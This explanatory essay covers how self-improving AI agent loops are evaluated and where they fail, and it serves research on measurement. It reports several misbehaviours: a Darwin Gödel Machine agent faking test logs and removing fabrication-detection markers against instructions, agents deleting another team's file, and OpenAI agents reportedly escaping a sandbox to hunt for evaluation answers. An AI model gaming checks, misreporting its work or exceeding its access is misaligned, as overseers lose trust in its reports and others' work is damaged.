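A test helps a loop only if different versions get different results on it. Suppose every agent in an archive passes the same 30 of 50 tasks, and none can pass 15 of the others. Only the remaining five tasks affect the ranking. Once the agents can do those five as well, they all score 35. A new version that is twice as reliable on harder problems of the same kind may also score 35, as may a version with a useless edit, so the loop can't use the score to choose between them.

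Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, improving from 50% to 58% raises an agent's chance of being selected as a parent by 38%, other things being equal, while improving from 90% to 98% raises it by only 1%. An agent with a perfect score can't become a parent, so the process would have to stop if every agent in the archive were perfect. At 50% on SWE-bench, the system was far from that point, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving in a longer run.

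Measures with no maximum score delay the point at which scores can no longer show improvement. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to reduce the number of steps needed to train a language model to a set standard. The human record was 2,990 steps. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips, the agents' best was 2,930. The measure could register this 2% gain and further ones, so the limit here was the difficulty of finding them.

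A test with a top mark can't measure improvement beyond that mark. The obvious remedy is a harder test, but people have to write it. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks change along with the agent, which creates other problems.

Cheating can also make a test look too easy for current models when it isn't. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) notes that Anthropic described Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, as saturated because its model passed nearly everything, but did not report an audit for cheating. In his study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, the average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating.

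### Higher scores without the work

This is usually called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The date program did this by storing the answers to its tests. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system of that name, describes two cases in a far more capable agent.

In the first case, the agent wrote a fake log showing that it had run tests on its code and passed them. It later read this log as evidence that its changes worked. The benchmark's own tests would still have failed bad code, so the fake log misled the agent more than the evaluator.

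The second case was a more serious failure of the loop. The researchers asked the system to stop inventing tool results like this. They had the software insert special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so that a marker in the model's own text would reveal a fabrication. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the fabrication. Another scored 2 after only two edits, because it had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and the checker had nothing to find.

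A loop that selected by score alone would choose the cheat over the honest agent. The cheat was also easier to find, since it took just two edits. A milder version occurred in SIFT, where the model proposing improvements sometimes suggested giving agents more time or more retries on the test.

How often agents do such things varies widely between models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, except those for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

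| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary as cheating, as well as fooling a scorer. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The cheating rates therefore don't directly measure score inflation. They also come from agents doing ordinary tasks, and an agent editing itself might cheat more or less often.

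Even the low rates could matter in a long search. If each of 80 self-edits had a 0.8% chance of involving a cheat, the chance of at least one cheat would be 47%. At 8%, it would be 99.9%. The search favours high-scoring edits, so an edit that cheats successfully is more likely than an average edit to become a parent. The true rates may also be higher than measured. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

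### What has reduced the cheating

Telling models not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In the study by Kouremetis, the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more than they had without the instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online to probing the test's infrastructure.

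Restricting access is more dependable. Autoresearch bars changes to the evaluation file, and SIFT limits which files an agent may change and rejects any edit to the test code. Fu and colleagues report that none of the edits that loosened the test got into their final experiments. These restrictions work only if the agent can't escape the sandbox. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. File restrictions also don't help when the answers were already in a model's training data. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched the logs of its own evaluations and found both leaked solutions and models gaming the graders.

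Zhang and colleagues saw less gaming when they hid the checker's code from the agent, but they give no rates. The agent that removed the markers did so while the code was hidden, so hiding it evidently wasn't enough. The researchers caught that agent through the archive, which records every edit and showed exactly what the agent had changed. But a person had to check the archive, and might have missed a subtler edit.

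Efroni plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on a person or another model to spot the cheating, but it catches only the exploits that someone thought to plant.

An audit on new tasks would expose stored answers. But if the same checker did the grading, the audit would miss the agent that removed the markers, because that agent would score 2.0 on any task. Catching it requires a different grader as well as different tasks.

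## When the system supplies its own signal

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good test. A system that judged its own changes would avoid this problem. Lenat's Eurisko partly judged its own changes, but one of its rules soon corrupted the judging.

### The rule that took the credit

Eurisko stored each concept as a "unit" and rated its worth from 0 to 1,000. Its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, were units too. One heuristic could therefore examine or change another, and the program rated each heuristic by how useful it had been (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*).

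Sometimes this worked well. One heuristic produced a more general version of another, H12, by replacing "and" with "or" in a condition that determined when H12 might apply. The new version matched far more situations but was relevant in no more of them than H12 had been. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each new heuristic only some chance of taking effect, recorded how each performed, and eventually kept two.

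Another machine-written heuristic, H59, quickly reached a rating of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it did so well. When he watched it run, he found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for discoveries that were all made by other heuristics.

The ratings depended on a record of who had discovered what, and the heuristics could write to that record. They could also change the rest of the program, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally moved a small part of the code to where the heuristics couldn't change it, which gave Eurisko something like Hofstadter's inviolate level. This stops a rule from falsifying the record, but it doesn't make ratings that haven't been tampered with more accurate.

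Eurisko's best-known successes relied on another source of judgment, the results of simulated battles. In 1981 and 1982 its fleets won the national tournament of a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them under the game's rules, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. One weapon, the energy gun, had two ratings. The first, for how useful the concept had been in Eurisko's own explorations, fell from 500 to 400 after attempts to draw analogies with other weapons led nowhere. The second, for how useful the gun was on a ship, fell from 500 to 100 because ships that carried it kept losing to heavily armoured ones. Only the second rating depended on who won the battles. Lenat, who weeded the program's rules by hand after every 12 hours or so of computing, claimed about 60% of the credit for the win.

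### When checking beats producing

A system's own judgment can help it improve if the system recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. For example, it can check a factorisation with one multiplication, even if finding the factors took many steps. Judging an essay is different, because a writer who can't tell why a paragraph is dull will have trouble both fixing it and grading it.

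The condition has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a model answers questions correctly with probability p, then checks its answers and keeps only those that pass. Correct answers pass with probability a, and wrong ones with probability b. Among the answers it keeps,

odds of being correct = p/(1 − p) × a/b

If p is 0.4, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1, and the share of correct answers rises from 40% to 67%. This 27-percentage-point gain is one measure of the generation–verification gap, which is how much better a model's output gets when its own checks filter it. If a equals b, there is no gain, however strict the checks are. Training the model on the answers it kept could make the gain last.

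Whether the gain can be repeated depends on the kind of mistakes the checker makes. If its mistakes are random, and each round of training brings the model up to the level of the filtered answers, two further rounds raise the share of correct answers to 86% and then 95%. But if the same 30% of wrong answers always pass and the rest always fail, the first round removes everything the checker can catch, and the share stays at 67%. A model that checks its own work is probably closer to the second case, because the misconception that produced a wrong answer can also make that answer look right.

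Evidence from current models is mixed. In 2025 Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that repeatedly checked and revised its proofs, and it reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct measurement, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote patches for software projects and also reviewed them. The benchmark's tests then established which patches worked.

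Early versions of the reviewer accepted 89% of the working patches and 85% of the failing ones. If 60% of all patches worked, filtering with such a reviewer would raise the share to only 61%. The last version accepted 47% of the working patches and 19% of the failing ones, which would raise the share to 79%, but it rejected more than half of the working patches. All versions used the same model, but the last one tried each patch on a scratch copy of the code before deciding. How well a reviewer separates working patches from failing ones therefore depends on how it checks them as well as on which model it uses. The size of the change is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the drop in the share of failing patches accepted runs from 12 to 80 percentage points.

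### Grading, voting and testing

The simplest way for a model to judge its own work is to read it and give it a score. This needs no answer key, so it can be used on any task, even one with no other signal. A common worry is that models are too lenient towards machine-written work. In another experiment by Iacob and colleagues, an AI reviewer accepted AI-written scientific papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. No human reviewers judged the AI-written papers, so they could have been better, but leniency seems more likely.

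A model can also answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. This works well when its wrong answers rarely match one another. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer appears only 7% of the time, so the correct one will usually win. But if the model swaps the day and month in 03/04/2025 80% of the time, a vote among five independent attempts will pick the right reading only about 6% of the time. Training on the winning answers would then make the model more consistent but less accurate. Voting also requires a program that can tell whether two answers match, which rules out most essays and designs.

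Lu similarly argues that taking the majority verdict of independent checks makes a checker more reliable if its verdicts are somewhat random but right more often than not on every case. Voting doesn't change which solutions the checker tends to accept, so it can't correct a wrong standard.

Finally, a model can write tests and run them. Running code can reveal things the model may not have predicted, such as a crash or an unexpected output. But someone or something still has to determine what the output should have been. For some tasks, it is enough to check a general property. A sorted list, for example, must be in order and contain the same items as before. For other tasks, the model has to guess the expected output, and if it misunderstood the task when writing the code, it can repeat the mistake in the test. Testing works best when a trusted program can supply the correct output for any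 input the model chooses.

### SpecForge: one search, several signals

*SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these signals using the same model, search method and budget. The system improves written specifications, which describe what each part of an existing program does. A model tries to rebuild the program from the specifications alone. When the rebuilt code fails a test, the model works out what the specification left unclear and revises it. In one charting library, a test failed because two counts of chart elements, 63 and 94, did not match. The model traced the mismatch to a missing detail about how to position the first element.

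The benchmark has 20 Python modules with 760 hidden tests. With GPT-4o as the model, different signals led to these results:

| Signal that guided the search | Hidden tests passed at the end |
|---|---|
| The hidden tests themselves | 94.8% |
| Tests the model wrote, checked by execution | 93.2% |
| The same with a much lower target for test coverage | 87.5% |
| The model's own score for the code | 73.6% |

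Replacing the model's tests with the hidden ones added only 1.6 points, even though that run could tune its specifications to the tests that measured the result. This is good evidence that the system wasn't just learning to satisfy its own tests. The specifications also helped GPT-4o translate programs into Java, a task outside the loop. It got 39.7% of the functions and other components fully right from the original source alone, 65.7% from the specifications alone, and 76.2% from both.

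The 19.6-point drop with self-scoring is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the difference between executing code and judging it, but the two signals also contained different information. The system ran the original program to find each test's expected output, so every test carried correct information about that program. The self-scoring model compared the rebuilt code with the specification, which might itself be wrong. If a specification said to round down when the original rounded up, code that rounded down would deserve a perfect score by that standard. A fairer comparison would include tests whose expected outputs the model had to guess, or would let the self-scoring model see the original program.

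Self-scoring was still useful. The search started at about 41% with the standard signal, so if the self-scored run started there too, it gained more than 30 points. A simpler search that used executed tests but refined one component at a time reached only 57.9%, so a better search method can more than make up for a weaker signal.

Cheng and colleagues did not test agreement among answers, so their experiment doesn't show where voting would rank. Only the specifications improve in this process, although the paper's title calls it recursive self-improvement. The search procedure stays fixed, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and the loop needs an existing program to copy.

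### Can a closed loop learn anything?

There is a general argument that it can't learn anything about the outside world. Let W be some fact about the world, and M the state of a model. The mutual information I(W; M) measures how much the model's state reveals about W. Suppose the model writes its own training material, grades it, and updates itself to a new state M′, with no input except random numbers unrelated to W. Then

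I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M)

This is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. A model with no information about whether a firm writes the day or the month first will not find out by inventing and grading a million invoices from that firm.

The theorem is correct, but it measures only the amount of information, not the computation needed to use it. The rules of Go fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. In the theorem's sense, a program that has the rules already has all the information about perfect play, even if it plays badly. It can therefore improve greatly without violating the inequality.

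DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero generated its own training signal in 2017. It started from random play, with the rules but no human games. At each turn it used a neural network to look ahead, which gave better moves than the network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to choose those moves and to predict the winner. The resulting program won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

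AlphaGo Zero played only against itself, but the rules of Go determined who won each game, so the result could correct the network when it had misjudged a position. Samuel's draughts program lacked such a correction when it trained by comparing one of its own judgments with another, so he had to set a fixed weight for pieces by hand. The rules of Go are a small amount of outside information, but a computer can apply them to any number of new games with very little computation.

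The same reply works for formal proofs, where the rules of logic take the place of the rules of Go. It works for code too, if a program can determine what the code should do. It also works for tasks with a simulator, but only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Under Traveller's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. This was a real improvement under the game's rules, but it would be useless to a navy. Lenat noted that a program learning from a simulator built on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could not arrive at Einstein's.

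No short set of rules can determine whether a research paper or a piece of advice is good. A model can still get better at writing them by judging its own work, because it has learned a great deal from human writing that it doesn't always apply. For example, it may recognise that a claim it has just written is unsupported. This could bring large gains, but they would come from knowledge the model already had in some form. The model can't find out how an untried experiment will turn out through self-judgment alone.

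In the *MetaRSI / RSI2* tally, the systems without a machine-checkable target learn from an environment's reward or from outcomes in their field. To the extent that these signals come from the outside world, the loops aren't closed in the theorem's sense, because each round can bring in new information.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Even when no program can judge a task directly, people may have examples of good judgments. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses such examples to improve its evaluators while those evaluators guide the improvement of other agents. It is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in place. Biologists use her name for the idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

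Each version in the archive contains agents that do the task, agents that evaluate it, and a "meta-agent" that edits the code of all of them, including its own. For scientific papers, the search works like this:

1. The system freezes one reviewer, which judges the work of every writer until the next checkpoint.
2. The meta-agent edits promising versions to create new ones. The system picks which versions to edit by the combined success of each one and all its descendants, so a version that scores poorly but leads to good ones can still be chosen.
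3. Meanwhile, the system tests new reviewers on an "anchor", a fixed set of papers for which it has a conference's decisions to accept or reject.
4. At the checkpoint, the reviewer with the best cautious score on the anchor takes over. The current one stays if there is a tie.
5. If the reviewer changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one, and judges old versions again when the search returns to them.

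The cautious score is a low estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, set so that the true accuracy should exceed it with 95% probability. A reviewer with 8 correct decisions out of 10 scores about 0.53, while one with 40 out of 50 scores about 0.69. This makes it harder for a new reviewer to win through a few lucky decisions.

Erasing scores keeps the search from mixing the standards of two reviewers. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, new reviewers hardly changed the ranking of versions. Judging everything again takes computing time, so the system doubles the interval between checkpoints. With this schedule, it redoes at most twice as many scores as there are evaluations in the run.

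Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed:

| Task | Judge of the final agents | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 difficult software tasks | Tests | 75.0% passed | 82.1% passed |
| Polyglot, 166 programming exercises | Tests | 69.9% passed | 71.7% passed |
| Scientific papers, 100 per writer | Four AI reviewers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted |
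| Olympiad proofs, 20 problems | Three AI graders | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 |

The coding results are the easiest to trust because they were scored by tests, but the differences are small. On DeepSWE the two agents passed 23 and 21 tasks, and on Polyglot 119 and 116. It's also unclear how much the changing reviewer contributed on DeepSWE. The reviewer had been replaced only three times when the search created the winning coder, and the reviewers used until then accepted nearly every patch, so their verdicts barely distinguished good coders from bad ones. The coder may have improved through shared code, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that both coder and reviewer used.

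The gain in paper writing is much larger, and most of it remains at about the same cost as the fixed search, where the writer reached 38.8%. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system, but without that reviewer the averages are still 25.7% for the fixed search and 43.7% for the best writer. However, the strictest reviewer accepted only 5% of the best writer's papers, while the most lenient accepted 86%. No human reviewers read them. The result shows that the writer got better at satisfying several AI reviewers, but not whether it wrote better science.

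The Red Queen system's best prover seems to have partly learned to write proofs that its own grader scores highly. That grader gave full marks to 12 of the prover's 20 proofs, whereas the other two graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. Each of the three gave full marks to 11 proofs from the pipeline by Huang and Yang, which had not developed alongside any of them. With the marks from the system's own grader left out, the prover averaged 4.03, about the same as the pipeline's 4.08 and still above the fixed search's 3.60.

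A smaller experiment compared versions of the system with parts switched off. A fixed reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer tell better writers from worse ones. Replacing reviewers avoided this. The benefit was less clear in proof grading. The full system's grader agreed with human grades 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a search in which graders could improve but never took over the judging. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a summary of the first version of the work, describes it as preliminary and in need of longer searches.

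### The anchor as a fixed evaluator

The system replaces its evaluators but judges them against an anchor that never changes, so it still depends on a fixed evaluator, one level up. Iacob and colleagues prove that this limits the number of replacements. Suppose the anchor has N equally weighted examples and the system checks every candidate on all of them. Each replacement must get at least one more example right than the last, so there can be at most N replacements. An evaluator that starts with 60 correct out of 100 can have at most 40 successors. Once an evaluator gets all 100 right, the anchor can't show that another is better.

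In practice the system estimates accuracy from samples, which weakens the guarantee. If each estimate may be off by up to 3 percentage points, a new reviewer could be up to 6 points worse than the one it replaces.

Moving the fixed standard up a level still has an advantage. No answer key exists for writing a good paper, but conferences have already accepted or rejected thousands of them. A reviewer that learns from 100 of these decisions can judge any number of new papers, much as the rules of Go can settle any number of new games. Unlike the rules of Go, the reviewer can misjudge new cases, and the writers are under constant pressure to find its mistakes.

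The anchor offers limited protection against this because its papers came from people, while the reviewer mostly judges machine-written ones. A reviewer could match every decision in the anchor and still accept papers with faults that only AI papers have. Iacob and colleagues tried to correct for this by collecting the AI papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates, about 30%. But the conference had accepted half of the human papers, and the new reviewer's accuracy on them was 80%, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed search. Nobody had established that the collected AI papers were bad, so later reviewers may have been rewarded for rejecting some good ones.

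The anchor also contains the conference's mistakes. If a new reviewer recognised a flaw that the human reviewers had missed, it would lose a point even though it was right. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post that the anchor ties evaluation to what its labels can measure. They hope to add other objectives and keep the anchor only as a guardrail, but they would need separate evidence that those objectives favour better work.

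Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the measured and true scores can drift apart when the improver adapts to the evaluation schedule. One way to limit the drift would be to renew the anchor with human judgments of the agents' latest work. Because the intervals double, a run of 12,288 evaluations has only 14 checkpoints. Having people judge 100 new papers at each checkpoint would take 1,400 judgments, which is a lot of work but far less than judging every paper the system writes.

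## Testing whether the improver itself got better

A better final system doesn't show that the improver got better, because a fixed improver can also keep producing better systems, as Liu and colleagues point out. Zhang and colleagues, however, took the Darwin Gödel Machine's rising coding scores as evidence that it was also getting better at improving itself.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates claims about a final system from claims about the process that produced it. A loop might produce a better system once but fail to when rerun, or it might produce gains every time with an improver that never changes. The paper proves three results about how an evaluation can mislead. The first two affect any claim that a system has improved, and the third affects claims about the improver.

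### Apparent gains from luck

Suppose a loop tests its initial system and then 99 proposals, one after another, and keeps any proposal that scores higher than the current version. Suppose also that every proposal is exactly as good as the initial system, so the scores differ only by luck.

The first proposal beats the initial system half the time. The loop accepts the second only if it has the highest of the three scores so far, which has a probability of 1/3. The third needs the highest of four, and so on. The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

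1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

With 1,000 useless proposals, the loop would accept about 6.5.

The loop ends up with the luckiest of its 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the first. For a system that has a 40% chance of passing each of 50 tests, one standard deviation is about 7 percentage points. The loop would then typically report a rise from 40% to about 57%, although nothing had improved. An audit on new tasks would on average find no gain, provided its errors didn't favour the selected version.

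This calculation assumes that each version's luck is independent. Real versions often fail the same tests, so their scores vary less. If luck affected every version identically, the loop would accept none of the useless proposals. The figure of 4.2 is therefore a reference point, and a particular loop could accept more or fewer.

Something similar happens in practice. SIFT's search without a judge raised its top score but not its result on the full benchmark. Chen and colleagues also describe Athanor, a system that automates research on training language models. When its developers retested 23 of its best candidates, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores for 19 of them.

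A null control measures how much luck contributes to a particular loop's gains. Researchers run the same loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, and see how far the score still rises. They also need to keep the audit tasks out of every choice they make, because picking the version with the highest audit score lets luck inflate the result again.

### How many tests a small gain takes

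Even without any selection, a small improvement takes a lot of testing to detect. Suppose one version passes 40% of tests and another passes 43%. A common standard is that a difference should be at least two standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by luck. For a difference of 3 percentage points, the standard error can be no larger than 1.5 points. If every test is independent, the number needed for each version is

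n = (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 0.015² ≈ 2,156

So each version needs over 2,100 tests at a minimum. Even then, a true difference of 3 points would reach the threshold only about half the time, because luck also affects the measured difference. Reaching it four times out of five would take about 4,350 tests per version.

Many benchmarks are far smaller, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks. At these pass rates, two versions that each attempted every task once would have to differ by almost 15 percentage points to meet the same standard. Testing can also cost more than the search. Testing a Darwin Gödel Machine agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. At that price, running 2,156 tests on each of two versions would cost about $25,000, more than the machine's whole run of 80 rounds.

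Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because some tasks are easy or hard for both and add little to the difference between their scores. Repeating the tasks also helps by reducing the effect of luck that varies between attempts, but it can't correct for a set of tasks that happens to suit one version.

### Acceptance rules that allow for noise

A loop could accept only changes that beat the current version by at least two standard errors. A useless change would still pass by luck about 2.3% of the time, so a long search would accept some. Among 99 useless changes, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%, even if every comparison uses new tests. Raising the threshold to 3.5 standard errors would reduce that chance to about 2%, but detecting a gain of the same size would then take three times as many tests.

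Most loops reuse the same tests for each comparison. Each proposal may draw on the results of earlier ones, so the versions gradually adapt to the quirks of those tests. Testing each version several times reduces the noise in a single comparison but doesn't prevent this adaptation. REUSE, an acceptance rule that Xiaojing Sun and colleagues designed for self-improving agents, has a guarantee that covers repeated use of the same tests. According to Chen and colleagues, it cut the share of wrongly accepted changes in live experiments from as much as 20.7% under existing methods to zero.

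A stricter rule also rejects more small but real gains. No rule based only on the immediate score would have kept the date program's better editing routine, however careful its statistics.

### Audits that share the judge's bias

The second result of Chen and colleagues is about errors that don't average out. Suppose the model that judges a system's answers gives too much credit to confident writing. The loop will tend to select versions that write confidently. If the final audit uses new tasks but a judge with the same weakness, the audit will count some of that confidence as improvement.

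On average,

audited gain − true gain = λ × rise in the judge's bias

Here the bias is the undeserved credit the judge gives, and λ is the fraction of it that the audit shares. λ is 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way, and 0 if the audit's errors are unrelated to the judge's. Suppose confident writing raises the judge's scores by 20 undeserved points over a run, and λ is 0.6. The audit will overstate the gain by 12 points, even with an unlimited supply of new tasks.

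Switching to another company's model doesn't guarantee a λ of zero. In a self-play experiment by Chenyu Zhou, a judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, as did a strict panel of three judges. In a milder case, the Red Queen Gödel Machine's prover lost its lead over a human-designed pipeline when the machine's own grader was removed from the panel.

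To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. It could be a program that directly checks the property in question, a panel of experts who largely agree, or a fixed set of labelled examples. Open-ended tasks often have no such reference.

Automated checks can have blind spots too. Jiaming Wang ran a robotics loop that accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. One check counted a reach as successful if it ended within a sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. In 123 rounds, the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every skill change the loop accepted.

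### When the system and its improver change together

Even if an audit is unbiased and has enough tasks to measure every gain precisely, comparing the gains made by an early improver and a later one might mislead researchers. In an ordinary run, the later improver works on a later version of the system, which may be easier or harder to improve regardless of which improver works on it.

Chen and colleagues give an example with two states of a task system, A and B. Both score zero. Any improver would gain 0.1 on average from A and 0.8 from B, perhaps because B is one small repair away from working. A run shows the earlier improver at A and the later one at B:

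| | Gain from state A | Gain from state B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1, observed | 0.8, not observed |
| Later improver | 0.1, not observed | 0.8, observed |

The two improvers are equally good, although the later one seems to be better by 0.7. Matching the starting systems by score doesn't help, because A and B have the same score.

The error can also go the other way. As a system nears the highest possible score, its gains may shrink even while its improver gets better. A tutor whose later pupils learn faster has the same problem, because she may have become a better tutor or may simply have quicker pupils.

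If each state of the task system always comes with the same improver, more runs of the same kind won't show whether the improver got better, because any results would also fit a theory in which the choice of improver makes no difference. In practice, two runs might reach the same state with different improvers, which would provide some evidence. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits comes close to pairing each state with a single improver.

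### The swap test

The way out is to observe one of the missing combinations directly. A swap test does this in four steps:

1. Save a copy of the earlier improver, the later improver and one starting system.
2. Let each improver work on its own identical copy of that starting system, with the same budget.
3. Audit the two resulting systems.
4. Repeat the whole procedure, because one run of either improver might be lucky.

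A coding agent that edits itself may be both the task system and the improver. Researchers can still run the test by having the original agent and a later version each edit a copy of the original agent's code.

The result applies only to the starting systems used. A later improver might be better than its predecessor at fixing subtle faults but no better at fixing obvious ones. It could then win when both start from a strong system and tie when both start from a weak one. Researchers therefore need to say whether their claim is about one starting system or an average over many.

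Another useful experiment, easily confused with the swap test, compares a run that may change its improver with one that keeps the original throughout. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor is an example. Such an experiment measures whether letting the improver change gives better results over a whole run. But the two runs soon reach different systems, so the experiment doesn't compare two improvers from the same starting point.

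An early swap test came from STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer), a 2023 program that used a language model to improve other programs and its own code. Its developers ran the improver from each iteration on the same held-out tasks, with the same initial solutions. The self-improved version did better with GPT-4, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. All three models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a system can edit its improver without making it better.

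In a more recent test, Dhruv Srikanth and colleagues used AIDE², a system they built to search for better AI research agents. They gave the role of improver to an agent the search had found and, separately, to one that people had designed. Each had three runs from the same starting point. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the comparison inconclusive.

### MetaRSI's two improvers

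*MetaRSI / RSI2*, the source of the earlier tally of 45 systems, also describes its own system, which provides the clearest positive result. Its improver can generate training data, edit the harness or retrain the model, and a scheduler decides which to do next. Each complete round of improvement, called a term, has a set budget. After each term, another component reads the record of what worked and rewrites the scheduler's instructions. The same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays every role, so the system gets no help from a stronger one.

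*MetaRSI / RSI2* reports that in the first term, the original improver raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. The researchers then made two copies of the resulting system. The original improver worked on one and the updated improver on the other, with the same budget and the same sealed tests. Averaged over five runs, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

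The updated system gained 10.9 points and then 7.2. The second gain was smaller because the system had become harder to improve, and the original improver produced an even smaller gain from the same point. Without the swap, someone might have concluded from the first two figures that the improver had got worse.

The updated improver was ahead on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Advantage of the updated improver |
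|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 1.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (software bugs and features) | 731 | 1.7 points |
| GPQA-D-hard100 (graduate-level science questions) | 100 | 2.6 points |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 3.3 points |

On AIME, 3.3 points is two problems out of 60, so the separate figures deserve less confidence than the pattern.

The result also does not show that the new improver is better in general. The update drew on a record of improving this same model, so the new instructions may be specific to this model and these kinds of task. A test on a different starting model would show whether they help elsewhere. The researchers also counted the resources used to produce the update separately, so the equal budgets cover only running the two improvers, not making the second one.

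They continued both paths for three more terms. By the fifth term, the path with updates had gained 26.2 points in total and the path without them 20.7. The gain per term shrank on both paths, from 7.2 to 1.4 with updates and from 4.9 to 0.7 without. From the third term on, the two improvers were working on different systems, so the comparison was no longer a swap test. Because the updated path had higher scores, it probably had less room to improve, so the later figures may understate its improver's advantage.

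### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

Most searches that edit agents select those with high scores to edit next. Wang and colleagues tested whether such agents have better descendants. They took the family trees of agents from completed runs of two self-improving coding systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, and compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants.

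The correlation between an agent's score and its best descendant's score was weak. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. On 60 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA. On Polyglot, it was 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.27 for SICA. An agent's own score therefore accounted for about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

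Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores an agent by its whole clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the number of tests the clade's members have passed by the number they have attempted. Suppose agent X passes 30 of 50 tests, and its three children pass 10 of 50 each. Agent Y passes 20 of 50, but its three children pass 35 of 50 each. A search based only on the agents' own scores would edit X. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour Y, because Y's clade has passed 125 of 200 tests, or 62.5%, while X's has passed 60 of 200, or 30%.

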